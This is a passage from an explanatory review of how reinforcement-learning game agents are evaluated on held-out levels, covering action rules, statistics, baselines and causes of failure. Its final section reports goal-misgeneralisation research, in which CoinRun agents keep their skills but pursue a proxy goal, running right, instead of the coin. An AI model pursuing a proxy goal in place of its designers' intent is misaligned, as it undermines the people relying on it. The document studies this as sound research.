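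A simpler option is to test every method after the same amount of training. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares this with choosing the best checkpoint, for language models trained on mathematics and code. Choosing the best checkpoint raised scores by 1.98 points for the existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. The main conclusions held, but several differences of less than a point changed direction.

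Some published scores combine results from successive versions of the network rather than measuring a single checkpoint. In Keshari's audit of twelve Procgen codebases, six of the eleven that test agents on held-out levels report a running average of recent episodes during training.

### Sampled or greedy actions

A PPO network gives each action a probability. At test time, the agent can either sample an action according to these probabilities or be greedy and always take the most probable one. The same network behaves almost identically under both rules when one action is much more probable than the others, but it can behave very differently when the probabilities are close.

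Keshari tested all 48 networks from the shorter runs under both rules, and measured the random floor on the same levels. These are the average returns on held-out levels:

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
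| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the player digs through dirt to collect diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. With sampled actions, the agents scored five times as much as random play, but with greedy actions the same networks scored about half as much as random play in all six training runs.

In Miner, the low held-out score under greedy play is not evidence that the agents memorised the training levels and failed to generalise, because greedy play did badly on the training levels too. It scored 1.21 there, against 1.24 for random play and 7.48 for sampled play.

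The action rule can even move an agent from one row of the four-outcome table to another. These are the returns in Heist after the longer runs:

| Action rule | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 |
| Greedy | 3.55 | 0.92 |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 |

With sampled actions, the networks scored high on the training levels and low on new ones, which suggests memorisation. With greedy actions, the same networks only matched random play on the training levels and scored well below it on new ones, which looks like underfitting.

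After the shorter runs, sampled play in Heist scored 2.88 on held-out levels, 0.27 below random play. The 95 percent interval for that difference, −0.86 to 0.31, includes zero, so there is no clear difference between the agents and random play. The success rates were about 29 percent for the agents and 32 percent for random play.

Sampling actions does not always raise scores. Greedy actions did better in all six FruitBot runs, perhaps because a stray move in that game can steer the robot into a wall or a harmful object. No single correction can therefore convert greedy scores into sampled ones.

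Most researchers don't seem to have made this choice deliberately. All eleven projects in Keshari's audit that test on held-out levels sample the actions of their PPO-style agents, but in nine of them the evaluation code inherits this rule from elsewhere in the program instead of setting it explicitly. That doesn't make their scores wrong, and the projects apply the same rule to training and held-out levels, but readers may not know how the agent chose its actions.

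### Why greedy play can be worse than random

The most likely explanation is that greedy agents get stuck. Suppose a character stands against a wall and the network gives "left" a slightly higher probability than any other action, though moving left does nothing there. If nothing else on the screen moves, the next image is identical, so an agent without memory keeps pressing "left" until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions will soon try something else, and so will a random player.

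*Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (2020) reports that a DQN agent scored −1.2 on one game level with deterministic actions and 105.8 with some randomness, which helped it escape from a corner. Random play alone did badly in that game, so the agent needed both its learned behaviour and a way to get unstuck.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains why new levels make this problem worse. On a training level, the agent has had time to learn what works, so it can safely commit to one action in each situation. On a new level, its choice may be wrong, and a policy that always makes the same choice will repeat the mistake.

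In one example game, the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A DQN agent either guessed the label of a new picture correctly on the first try or repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended. An agent with memory could instead try the labels from most to least likely.

Without memory, the agent does best by guessing at random in the right proportions. If label y is correct with probability p(y) and the agent guesses it with probability π(y), the expected number of guesses is

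$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The expected number of wrong guesses is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). Suppose there are two possible labels, with probabilities of 64 and 36 percent. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent should guess the likelier label four times in seven. It will then make slightly less than one wrong guess per picture on average. A greedy agent always guesses the likelier label, so it will get stuck on the other 36 percent of pictures.

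A network's action probabilities need not match these ideal proportions, because ordinary training does not measure how uncertain the agent should be on a new level. Ghosh and colleagues also trained PPO agents on only 50 levels of Procgen's Maze. The agents' return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy they had started with. This would happen if the agents grew more committed to wrong choices, though there may be other causes.

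Keshari also considered an explanation specific to Procgen. The games offer 15 actions, but only 4 to 11 have distinct effects, depending on the game. In Miner, for example, the three leftward moves do the same thing. If the network gives each of these a probability of 15 percent and "up" 25 percent, the total probability of going left is 45 percent, but the greedy rule picks "up".

To test this, Keshari added together the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable group. This changed the choice on 38 percent of held-out steps in Miner and 73 percent in Heist, but the agents scored slightly lower than before, at 0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist. The result counts against the split-preference explanation and makes repeated failure a more likely explanation.

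It does not settle the question, though. The groups included only actions that had the same effect in every situation Keshari sampled, so actions that are equivalent only in some situations stayed separate. The new rule also lowered scores in StarPilot, where the choice of rule should hardly matter, so some groups may have been wrong.

A method from *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) could test for loops more directly. It runs a greedy policy on planning problems twice, once as normal and once always choosing the best action that leads to an unvisited state. If a similar rule restored the Miner agents' scores, loops would be the main problem.

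### Which levels the agent plays

The choice of held-out levels can also change the result, even when they all come from the same small set. Procgen selects new levels at random for each test unless the experimenter fixes the random seed. Keshari therefore tested every network on three random selections, with 128 episodes in each.

In Heist, after the longer runs, the two types of network had somewhat different held-out returns. Across the three selections, the p-value for this difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the networks were equally good, and researchers often call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The same networks would therefore have differed significantly on one selection but not on another. The difference in their generalisation gaps was more robust, with a p-value of at most 0.019 on every selection.

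Fixing the seed gives every agent, including the random player, the same levels and lets other researchers repeat the test on them, but it doesn't make those levels more representative. When there are only 100 held-out levels, it is even better to play each one equally often, so that the score doesn't depend on how often each happens to be drawn.

### One attempt or the best of ten

The Mario win rates from Arimura and colleagues count the best of ten attempts at each level. If the chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

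$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent with a 20 percent chance per attempt will therefore win the level about 89 percent of the time:

| Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one win in ten |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

Best-of-ten scoring is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can complete a level, but it does not show how reliably the agent plays. It also makes good agents hard to compare, since success rates of 20 and 50 percent per attempt become 89 and 99.9 percent over ten attempts.

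A best-of-ten score can't be converted into a success rate per attempt. Arimura and colleagues' best agent won 85.5 percent of held-out levels at least once in ten attempts. Its success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 18 percent, if it had the same chance on every level, to 85.5 percent, if it always won some levels and never won the others.

Random players also benefit from extra attempts, so researchers need to score them by the same rule. Greedy agents may not benefit. In a game with no randomness, a greedy agent plays a given level identically every time, so researchers learn no more from ten attempts than from one.

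*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) uses the opposite rule, scoring a policy by its worst result over several generated levels so that one lucky level can't inflate its score. This measure is demanding, because an agent with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of ten levels has only an 11 percent chance of clearing them all.

### Episodes, levels and training runs

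Scores vary with luck within an episode and differences between levels, and also because two training runs of the same algorithm can produce agents of different quality. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to testing rats in a maze. A researcher who wants to know how well a breed of rat learns has to test many rats, because any one of them may be unusually quick or lazy. Similarly, a researcher can learn little about an algorithm from one trained network.

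Training scores may not reveal these differences. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports runs that differed only in their random seed. Two of them had training success rates of 39 and 37 percent, but succeeded in 67 and 39 percent of evaluation episodes.

Suppose a researcher tests S training runs on the same K levels, with n episodes per level for each run. If no run is especially good at particular levels, the earlier formula for the variance of the average score gains a term for training runs:

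$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{SKn}$$

where each σ is the standard deviation from one source. Suppose success rates vary by 6 percentage points between runs and 20 between levels, and luck within an episode adds 46. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, then depends on how the researcher divides the testing:

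| Training runs | Levels | Episodes per level and run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |

Running a hundred times as many test episodes barely reduces the error, but spreading the original thousand over five training runs almost halves it. The extra runs also need training, which usually takes far more compute than testing.

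Repeated tests of one network are not independent runs, so treating three tests each of six networks as 18 runs makes the margin of error too small. Keshari avoids this by averaging the three tests of each network before comparing runs. *Credit Where It Matters* repeats its whole evaluation three times and makes the same distinction, describing the spread of the results as variation in testing a fixed checkpoint.

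An average from only a few runs is very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, a 95 percent confidence interval from three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the average. With ten runs, it extends about 0.7. *CRAX* (2026) reports the effect of adding runs on eight simulated control tasks. One measure of the interval's width fell from about 90 percent with two runs to 40 with three and 22 with five. With ten runs, it was still around 30 percent on the hardest tasks.

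Even ten runs can be too few to reveal rare but serious failures. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 percent of DQN's training runs on a simple navigation task went very badly. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60 percent chance of including none of these failures, which would make the algorithm look better and more consistent than it is. An interquartile mean can also hide them because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores. That can be useful when averaging over many games of different difficulty, but not when researchers need to know about the failures.

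These uncertainties affect published comparisons on Procgen. Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed results from ten runs per game and estimated how likely one method was to beat another on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC, which its developers had reported as an improvement on a method called PLR, had only a 40 to 50 percent chance of beating it. For several other reported improvements, the probability was 50 to 70 percent. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of all runs, with intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling the runs within each game.

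### What to compare the score with

The random floor takes only minutes to measure, and researchers should measure it on both the training and the held-out levels. Random play in Heist scored 3.54 on Keshari's training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, a gap of 0.39 for a player that has learned nothing. This could easily be chance, but subtracting each floor from the corresponding score removes any such difference. The sampled agents' gap after the longer runs then falls from 3.94 to

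$$(6.94-3.54)-(3.00-3.15)=3.55$$

so most of the gap remains.

Beating random play is still a low standard. Blind agents, whose scores set the zero of Procgen's normalised scale, can learn simple habits such as running right and jumping. In CoinRun, they score about 5, compared with 3.28 for random play in Keshari's tests. The sampled agents scored 5.72, well above random play but only a little above the blind agents. In Dodgeball, the sampled agents scored 1.09, more than twice the random-play score but below the blind agents' score of about 1.5.

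Researchers also need an upper reference to judge how much room for improvement remains. In small games with known rules, they can calculate the optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) does this, setting random play at 0 and optimal play at 1. For most Procgen games, the highest possible return is a reasonable substitute, since Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99 percent of levels are solvable. An agent trained on the held-out levels is another useful reference, as in the Atari experiments.

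Keshari's agents were weak, with an average normalised return of only 0.19 on held-out levels after the shorter runs. This was partly because the training left out the usual rescaling of rewards and ran few copies of each game in parallel. Better-trained agents often have a clearer favourite action, so the rule for choosing actions may matter less for them. The study also covers only half of Procgen's games and one learning algorithm. The BigFish agents scored more than three times as much as random play, but one type of network averaged 4.42 and the other 1.22, so with six runs per game the study could not establish whether the agents were better than random. Keshari acknowledges choosing the statistical tests after seeing some of the results. These limits do not undermine the basic finding in Miner, where the same networks scored far above random play under one rule and below it under the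 other in every run.

### What to report

A report of a held-out test should include:

- **Checkpoint:** how the researchers chose it, and whether any test levels influenced the choice.
- **Action rule:** sampled or greedy, with the same rule on training and held-out levels. If the policy spreads its probabilities widely, report both.
- **Levels:** the exact level seeds, how often the agent played each one, and the random seed for any selection.
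- **Attempts:** whether the score is an average, a best of several attempts or a worst case. If it is a best of several, give the success rate per attempt as well.
- **Training runs:** the number of independent runs and the score of each, with repeated tests of the same network averaged first.
- **Reference scores:** random play on both sets of levels under the same scoring rule, a stronger simple player such as a blind agent, and an estimate of the best achievable score.
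- **Statistical tests:** which comparisons the researchers planned before seeing the results, and how they allowed for testing several games.

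## Why an agent with a real skill can fail a held-out level

An agent can score high on its training levels and low on a held-out one without having memorised anything. The held-out level may be harder, look different, hide information the agent needs or come from a different designer. The agent may also be unsure what to do there and keep repeating a wrong guess. Researchers can check for each cause separately.

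### A harder level

A harder level lowers an agent's score even if the agent plays as well as before. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of clearing each pit, it will finish a level with three pits about 86 percent of the time, but a level with twelve pits about 54 percent of the time.

To measure how hard a level is, researchers can train a specialist on that level alone. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, did this for a simple version of Zelda, in which the player has to grab a key and reach a door without getting killed. They trained some agents on four of the game's five human-made levels and others on the fifth alone, for 60 million steps each. These are the average scores on the fifth level:

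| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Random play | 0.18 |
| Trained on the other four levels | 1.91 |
| Specialist | 5.93 |
| Maximum possible | 8.00 |

The agents trained on four levels scored between 6.95 and 8.17 on those levels and at least five points lower on the fifth. A specialist on the first level scored 6.97 there, about one point more than the specialist on the fifth level scored on its own. The fifth level may be slightly harder, but difficulty explains only a small part of the drop.

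A specialist's score is hard to interpret without its training budget. In the Mario experiment, a specialist trained on stage 3-3 for all 3 million steps would roughly show what the algorithm can achieve there. One trained for about 97,000 steps, the amount each training stage received, would show how well the algorithm can learn the stage with that much practice. The second specialist could fail where the first succeeds, so a report should state which budget it used.

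It also helps to compare how the two agents play. Teoh and colleagues mapped the squares that agents visited in a grid game where they had to collect three goals and avoid lava. The specialist took efficient routes, while the agent trained on many layouts wandered until it came across the goals. The score alone would not have distinguished this wandering from, for example, a direct route through too much lava.

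A specialist's failure does not prove that a level is impossible, because the specialist may never have found the reward, like the single-level agents in Procgen. Human scores can show that a level is playable. In the Sonic benchmark, people scored more than twice as much as the best agents on the held-out acts. However, people already know that spikes hurt and that ladders are for climbing, so their success does not show that an agent could have learned to solve those acts from the training levels.

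### Unfamiliar appearance

A network learns to respond to patterns of pixels, and new scenery can change those patterns even where the obstacles are the same. Restyling a training level without altering its layout tests this directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained agents on one CoinRun level for 100 million steps, then changed only the background. The success rate of ordinary PPO agents fell from 100 percent to 34.6 percent.

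The layout was the same, so stored button presses would still have worked. The agents must therefore have been using the picture, including parts that were irrelevant to where to jump. But because they trained on only one level, the experiment cannot show whether they had a general skill that the new background disrupted.

Lee and colleagues then made appearance a less reliable guide during training by passing most of the images through a small convolutional layer with random weights, which distorted colours and textures but left objects roughly in place. They drew new weights at every training iteration, so the agent saw the same scenes in different styles. They also penalised the network if its internal features for the distorted image differed from those for the original. At test time, the agent averaged its action probabilities over ten random distortions.

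Agents trained this way succeeded 78.1 percent of the time on the restyled level. Agents trained with varied brightness, contrast and saturation succeeded 43.1 percent of the time, and those trained with dropout did worse than agents trained with no intervention. In a broader CoinRun test with unfamiliar backgrounds, floors and obstacles, the success rate was 58.7 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for agents trained with random blocks of colour over the image. Unfamiliar appearance had caused many of the failures, since changing only the agent's view of the game prevented them.

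Testing an agent on restyled training levels is most informative when it is also tested on new layouts in familiar scenery. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 percent of attempts at its training levels, 85 percent at new layouts in the same scenery and 40 percent at restyled training levels. Its main weakness is handling unfamiliar scenery, and training on more layouts in the old scenery would probably help little. If it instead scored 40 percent on the new layouts and 85 percent on the restyled levels, scenery would matter little, and memorisation of the layouts would be a serious possibility.

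The new style must also leave the necessary information visible. If the restyled enemies blend into the background, the level would be harder for a person too.

### New mechanics and missing information

Any agent, however skilled, can fail a level when its observations leave out information it needs. Suppose a game has normal ground and ice that look identical, and a character has to jump earlier on ice. An agent that sees one image at a time must treat both surfaces the same way. If each surface appears in half the levels, an agent that always jumps at the right time for normal ground will fail the half with ice.

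Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose a condition that rules out tests like this. There should be a single policy that is optimal on every training and test level. With R(π, c) as the expected return of policy π on level c, some policy π* must satisfy

$$R(\pi^*, c) = \max_{\pi} R(\pi, c) \quad \text{for every level } c$$

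In reinforcement learning, the best action for a given observation can differ between training and held-out levels, because it may depend on something the agent cannot observe. An image classifier does not have this problem, because a picture of a dog does not become a picture of a cat in the test set. Irpan and Song give the example of a simulated robot that observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. If the experimenter changes the gravity, the robot may need a different movement even though the observation is the same.

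An agent trained only on the icy level will jump early and do well, which makes the level look fair even if it isn't. An agent trained on all the levels, including the icy one, is a better control. If it also fails, and the algorithm normally learns levels of this difficulty, the observation probably lacks something that the agent needs.

The experimenter can restore the condition in two ways. One is to add the hidden quantity to the observation, for example by displaying the friction. The other is to give the agent a history of its observations and actions. A character that slides after its first step is on ice, so an agent that remembers the slide can jump earlier. Teoh and colleagues used the second method, giving their simulated robots the two previous observations and actions along with the current observation.

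They argue that Mario needs no such addition because the coins, enemies and bricks are visible. This is reasonable for most stages, as long as the input also shows how fast things are moving. It is less convincing for castle stages such as 4-4 and 7-4, where the corridor repeats until the player takes the correct route and nothing on the screen marks that route. An agent meeting one of these stages for the first time would have to find the route by trial and error.

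Memory can also give an agent a new way to memorise levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes from Procgen's Maze, with the walls and the goal hidden. The agent could bump into walls to work out which training maze it was in, then follow the route for that maze. It solved 85 percent of the training mazes but did about as well as random play on new ones.

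Irpan and Song's condition guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that an agent could have learned it. Suppose a held-out level introduces a spiked enemy that kills Mario when he lands on it. The spikes are visible, so one policy could stomp on ordinary enemies and avoid spiked ones. But if stomping on enemies always worked in training, the agent had no incentive to learn the exception.

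### Levels from another source

Agents can also become specialised in the patterns of a level generator. Justesen and colleagues wrote generators for four games and trained their agents on a newly generated level in every episode. They tested the agents on 30 difficult generated levels and on the five human-made levels of each game. In the table below, a score of 0 is random play and 1 is the maximum possible score. The last column averages the five human-made levels. Each row shows whichever of two training methods did better on the difficult generated levels.

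| Game | Difficult generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Zelda | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Frogs | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Boulderdash | 0.18 | 0.10 |

In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the agents won 57 percent of attempts on difficult generated levels and none on human-made ones. They kept getting new levels during training, so they could hardly have memorised individual ones. They had learned a skill that worked only on the generator's levels. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems while dodging fireballs, the agents' skill transferred completely to human-made levels, although that result comes from a single training run.

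In Zelda, agents trained on four human-made levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, while those trained on generated levels scored at most 0.96, even when the supply of levels was endless. This result comes from only one test level, but it suggests that more training levels do not always make a fairer test, because the source of the levels also matters.

To compare generated levels with human-made ones, Justesen and colleagues converted 1,000 generated levels per game and the human-made levels into grids of tile types, reduced each grid to two numbers and plotted the results. In Boulderdash, all five human-made levels lay far from the generated ones, probably because the generator produced more cave-like layouts. In Frogs, one human-made level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces.

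The other four Frogs levels lay near a group of generated ones, but the agents won none of them. A plot that reduces each level to two numbers cannot capture every detail that matters to a player, so it can point to a possible reason for failure but cannot show that two sets of levels are equally suitable. Testing the agent on new levels from both sources is a more reliable check.

### Uncertainty on a new level

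An agent can also fail because it commits to a guess. Suppose each level ends at three doors, with a picture above them that shows which one is the exit. The agent has learned what every picture in its training levels means, but on a new level it can only estimate that the doors have a 60, 30 and 10 percent chance of being the exit. Finding the exit earns 10 points, each wrong door loses 1 point, and the episode ends after five tries.

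An agent that keeps choosing the most probable door finds the exit 60 percent of the time. Otherwise it tries the same wrong door five times, so its expected return is

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 5 = 4$$

An agent that remembers which doors it has tried can go through them from most to least likely. It always finds the exit, after an average of half a wrong try:

$$10 - (0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2) = 9.5$$

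Both agents understand the pictures equally well, and both score 10 on the training levels. Their first choice there is always correct, so training doesn't reward learning what to do after a mistake. Picking a door at random each time would find the exit within five tries about 87 percent of the time, and greedy play can do worse than that.

Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the agent cannot see everything that determines the outcome. In this case the whole game may be on the screen, but the agent has seen too few levels to know what all of it means. If D is the evidence from the training levels, many possible games M are consistent with it, with probabilities P(M | D). The agent should choose a policy that does well on average across them:

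$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where J_M(π) is the expected return of π in game M. If those probabilities are right, this average is also the expected return at test time.

The policy that does best on held-out levels may never be the best one in training. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can follow a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows of every enclosure. Peeking works 95 percent of the time. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so peeking there wastes time. In a new zoo, peeking is more reliable if the robot reads fewer than 95 percent of unfamiliar maps correctly.

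### Exploring a new level

Zisselman and colleagues tested whether exploration could help such agents. They first trained agents on 200 levels of a Procgen game to visit as many different states as possible, rewarding them for images that differed from those earlier in the episode. In Maze, these agents had a generalisation gap of 1.7 percent on this objective, compared with 38.8 percent for agents trained to reach the goal. The gaps were 8.5 and 27.5 percent in Jumper, and 4.3 and 13.1 percent in Miner. Exploring does not depend on where the goal is, so the agent has less to memorise about each level.

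Their algorithm, ExpGen, combines an explorer with ten ordinary agents. If enough of the ten choose the same action, ExpGen takes it. If they disagree, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, which may lead somewhere the agents recognise. The table compares ExpGen with PPO and two other methods. LEEP, from Ghosh and colleagues, also combines several policies but acts more randomly when they disagree. IDAAC trains the network to ignore irrelevant features of the image. These are the average returns on held-out levels over ten training runs:

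| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

Solving a level in Maze or Heist earns a reward of 10, so ExpGen solved 83 percent of held-out mazes and 74 percent of held-out Heist levels. Part of the improvement in Heist came from better play overall, since the training return also rose, from 6.1 to 9.4. The gap between training and held-out returns still fell, from 3.7 to 2.0.

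The remedy that helps an agent on held-out levels suggests why it failed. Ignoring irrelevant features helped greatly in BigFish, where the colours of the fish vary, but not at all in Maze. Exploration helped most in the two maze-like games and did not help in Leaper. Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that exploration can be dangerous where a wrong move is fatal. An agent that searches a maze until it finds the cheese has also solved the level without working out the route from the picture, so its score is not evidence that it can do so.

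Exploration during training can help too. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this in a grid of 25 squares. In training, each agent always starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. In the test, it starts in the bottom left. The agents store a separate value for every square and action, with no neural network, so they cannot apply what they learn about one square to another.

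Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. One agent usually took the action it currently thought best and occasionally a random one. It soon settled on the top row and learned little about the rest of the grid. The other gave a bonus to actions it had rarely tried, choosing the action a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where Q is the estimated future reward, N counts how often the agent has tried that action in square s, t is the number of steps so far and c sets the size of the bonus. Both agents learned the training route perfectly, but only the second reliably found the best route from the new start.

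In Procgen, Jiang and colleagues used disagreement among several value estimates to guide the agent's exploration. With 200 training levels per game, the median held-out score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm they built on. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that part of the benefit comes from the network learning better features when it sees more varied situations. The grid has no network, so better features cannot explain the result there, but they may contribute in Procgen alongside the effect seen in the grid.

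Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to agents that learn by copying people. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, they asked people to play 200 levels each of Maze and Heist. Some saw the whole level, while others saw only the area around their character and had to explore. Across 100 of the mazes, people who saw the whole level needed about 29 steps on average, and those who had to explore needed about 52. The agents that copied them saw the full image in both cases.

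Both kinds of agent did almost perfectly on the training levels. As training continued, the agents that had copied the explorers kept improving on new levels, while the others got slightly worse. Longer demonstrations also supply more data, but another Maze agent trained on enough ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps still generalised poorly.

The same method worked for a robot that inserts pegs into holes. After learning from demonstrations with two shapes, the robot succeeded on 20 and 17 percent of attempts with two new shapes. These rates rose to 100 and 96 percent when the demonstrators could not see the hole's shape. The accompanying theory includes an error term proportional to √(I/m), where m is the number of tasks demonstrated and I measures how much the demonstrator's choices depend on information about the particular task. Halving I reduces this term as much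 as doubling the number of tasks.

### Whether a fragile skill counts as learned

An agent that clears thousands of new CoinRun levels but fails when the background changes has arguably still learned to play. It could not have cleared the new levels from memory, and every skill has limits. A cyclist who falls off a bicycle with reversed steering still knows how to ride. Calling the agent's failure memorisation would also suggest the wrong remedy, because the agent already copes with new layouts and needs more varied backgrounds.

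The opposing argument is that the background has nothing to do with jumping, so an agent that fails the jump when the background changes has learned to respond only to pits in certain pictures, not to pits in general. The first view can also make it too easy to defend an agent that has memorised its training levels. Every held-out level differs from those levels in some way, so one could always say that the agent's skill is limited to them.

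Irpan and Song's condition helps with the clearest cases. If the agent could not have known that the ground was icy, its failure is no evidence against its skill. If only the background changed, a policy that ignored it would have succeeded, so the failure shows a limit to what the agent learned. The spiked enemy is harder to judge because the right response was possible, but nothing in training taught it.

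Irpan and Song point out that what counts as memorisation depends on what counts as a different environment. An agent may handle every random starting position in a simulator but fail when the gravity changes. It has generalised across starting positions but is still specialised to one strength of gravity. Similarly, it is more accurate to say that the CoinRun agent clears new layouts in familiar scenery than that it has learned the game or memorised its levels.

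## Why an agent can pass a held-out level without the intended behaviour

A pass on a held-out level can mislead as easily as a failure. The agent may have passed by relying on a crude habit, or by pursuing a different goal that happens to lead to the same place as the intended one. The level may also be less new to the agent than the researchers think.

### Running right and jumping

In most platform games the exit is somewhere to the right. An agent that holds "right" and keeps jumping will therefore clear some levels without using the screen, and it will clear new levels about as often as old ones. Its generalisation gap is close to zero, but it has not learned to respond to pits or enemies.

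Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a simple *CoinRun* player that always moved right, sometimes adding a jump or a downward press at random. On levels where the coin could be anywhere, it got the coin 55.5 percent of the time. An agent trained for 200 million steps got it 59.1 percent of the time.

Similarly, in *My entry (Video)* (2009), a mailing-list thread for a Mario competition, one entrant reported scoring only slightly more than twice as much as the supplied ForwardAgent, which did little besides run forward and avoid gaps.

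Random play is a weak baseline in these games because a random player spends so much time standing still or going back. Its score also depends on which buttons the experimenter provides. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) describes agents for stage 1-1 that can only stand still, move right or jump, so even a random player can never go back.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 12 video games for language models. In its version of Mario, the character always runs right and the model decides only how high to jump. The 15 models scored between 18.7 and 38.0, while human novices scored 100. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 0.0 in eight of the other 11 games, so much of its 18.7 in Mario probably came from the automatic running. Testing a player that always chose the same jump height would show how many points a model can get without adjusting its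 jumps.

A constant-action agent repeats one action or a short fixed pattern. Researchers should choose the pattern on the training levels, since choosing it on the held-out levels would give the agent an unfair advantage. The blind agent whose score marks zero on Procgen's scale is a stronger baseline, because training can teach it the best mix of actions for a player that sees nothing.

The choice of reference can change the conclusion. On held-out CoinRun levels, Keshari's agents (5.72) covered 36 percent of the distance from random play (3.28) to a perfect score of 10:

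$$\frac{5.72-3.28}{10-3.28}\approx 0.36$$

Measured from the blind agent's score of about 5, they covered only 14 percent:

$$\frac{5.72-5}{10-5}\approx 0.14$$

Researchers can also run the constant-action agent on the held-out levels before they test anything else. If it clears a level, another agent's pass on that level is poor evidence of skill, so it makes sense to report results on the remaining levels separately.

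### A coin that never moved

Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent did only a little better than the simple player because it wasn't heading for the coin. They based their test on an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021).

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues show their own agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

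Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the designer intended. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the agents could still navigate levels they had never played.

More held-out levels of the usual kind would not have revealed the problem. Take two equally skilled agents, one that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end. On every level c that the ordinary generator can make, both end up at the coin:

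$$R(\pi_{\text{coin}}, c) = R(\pi_{\text{right}}, c)$$

A researcher could test both agents on a million of these levels and find no difference in return. To tell them apart, the researcher would need a level that the generator never produces.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin had some influence on them.

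The agents' behaviour fitted both "go right" and "head for the wall" as goals. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

PPO also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward but does not choose actions. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin from the one learned by the part of the network that chooses actions.

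Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in variants of two other Procgen games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze | The goal is a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89 percent) |
| Heist | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

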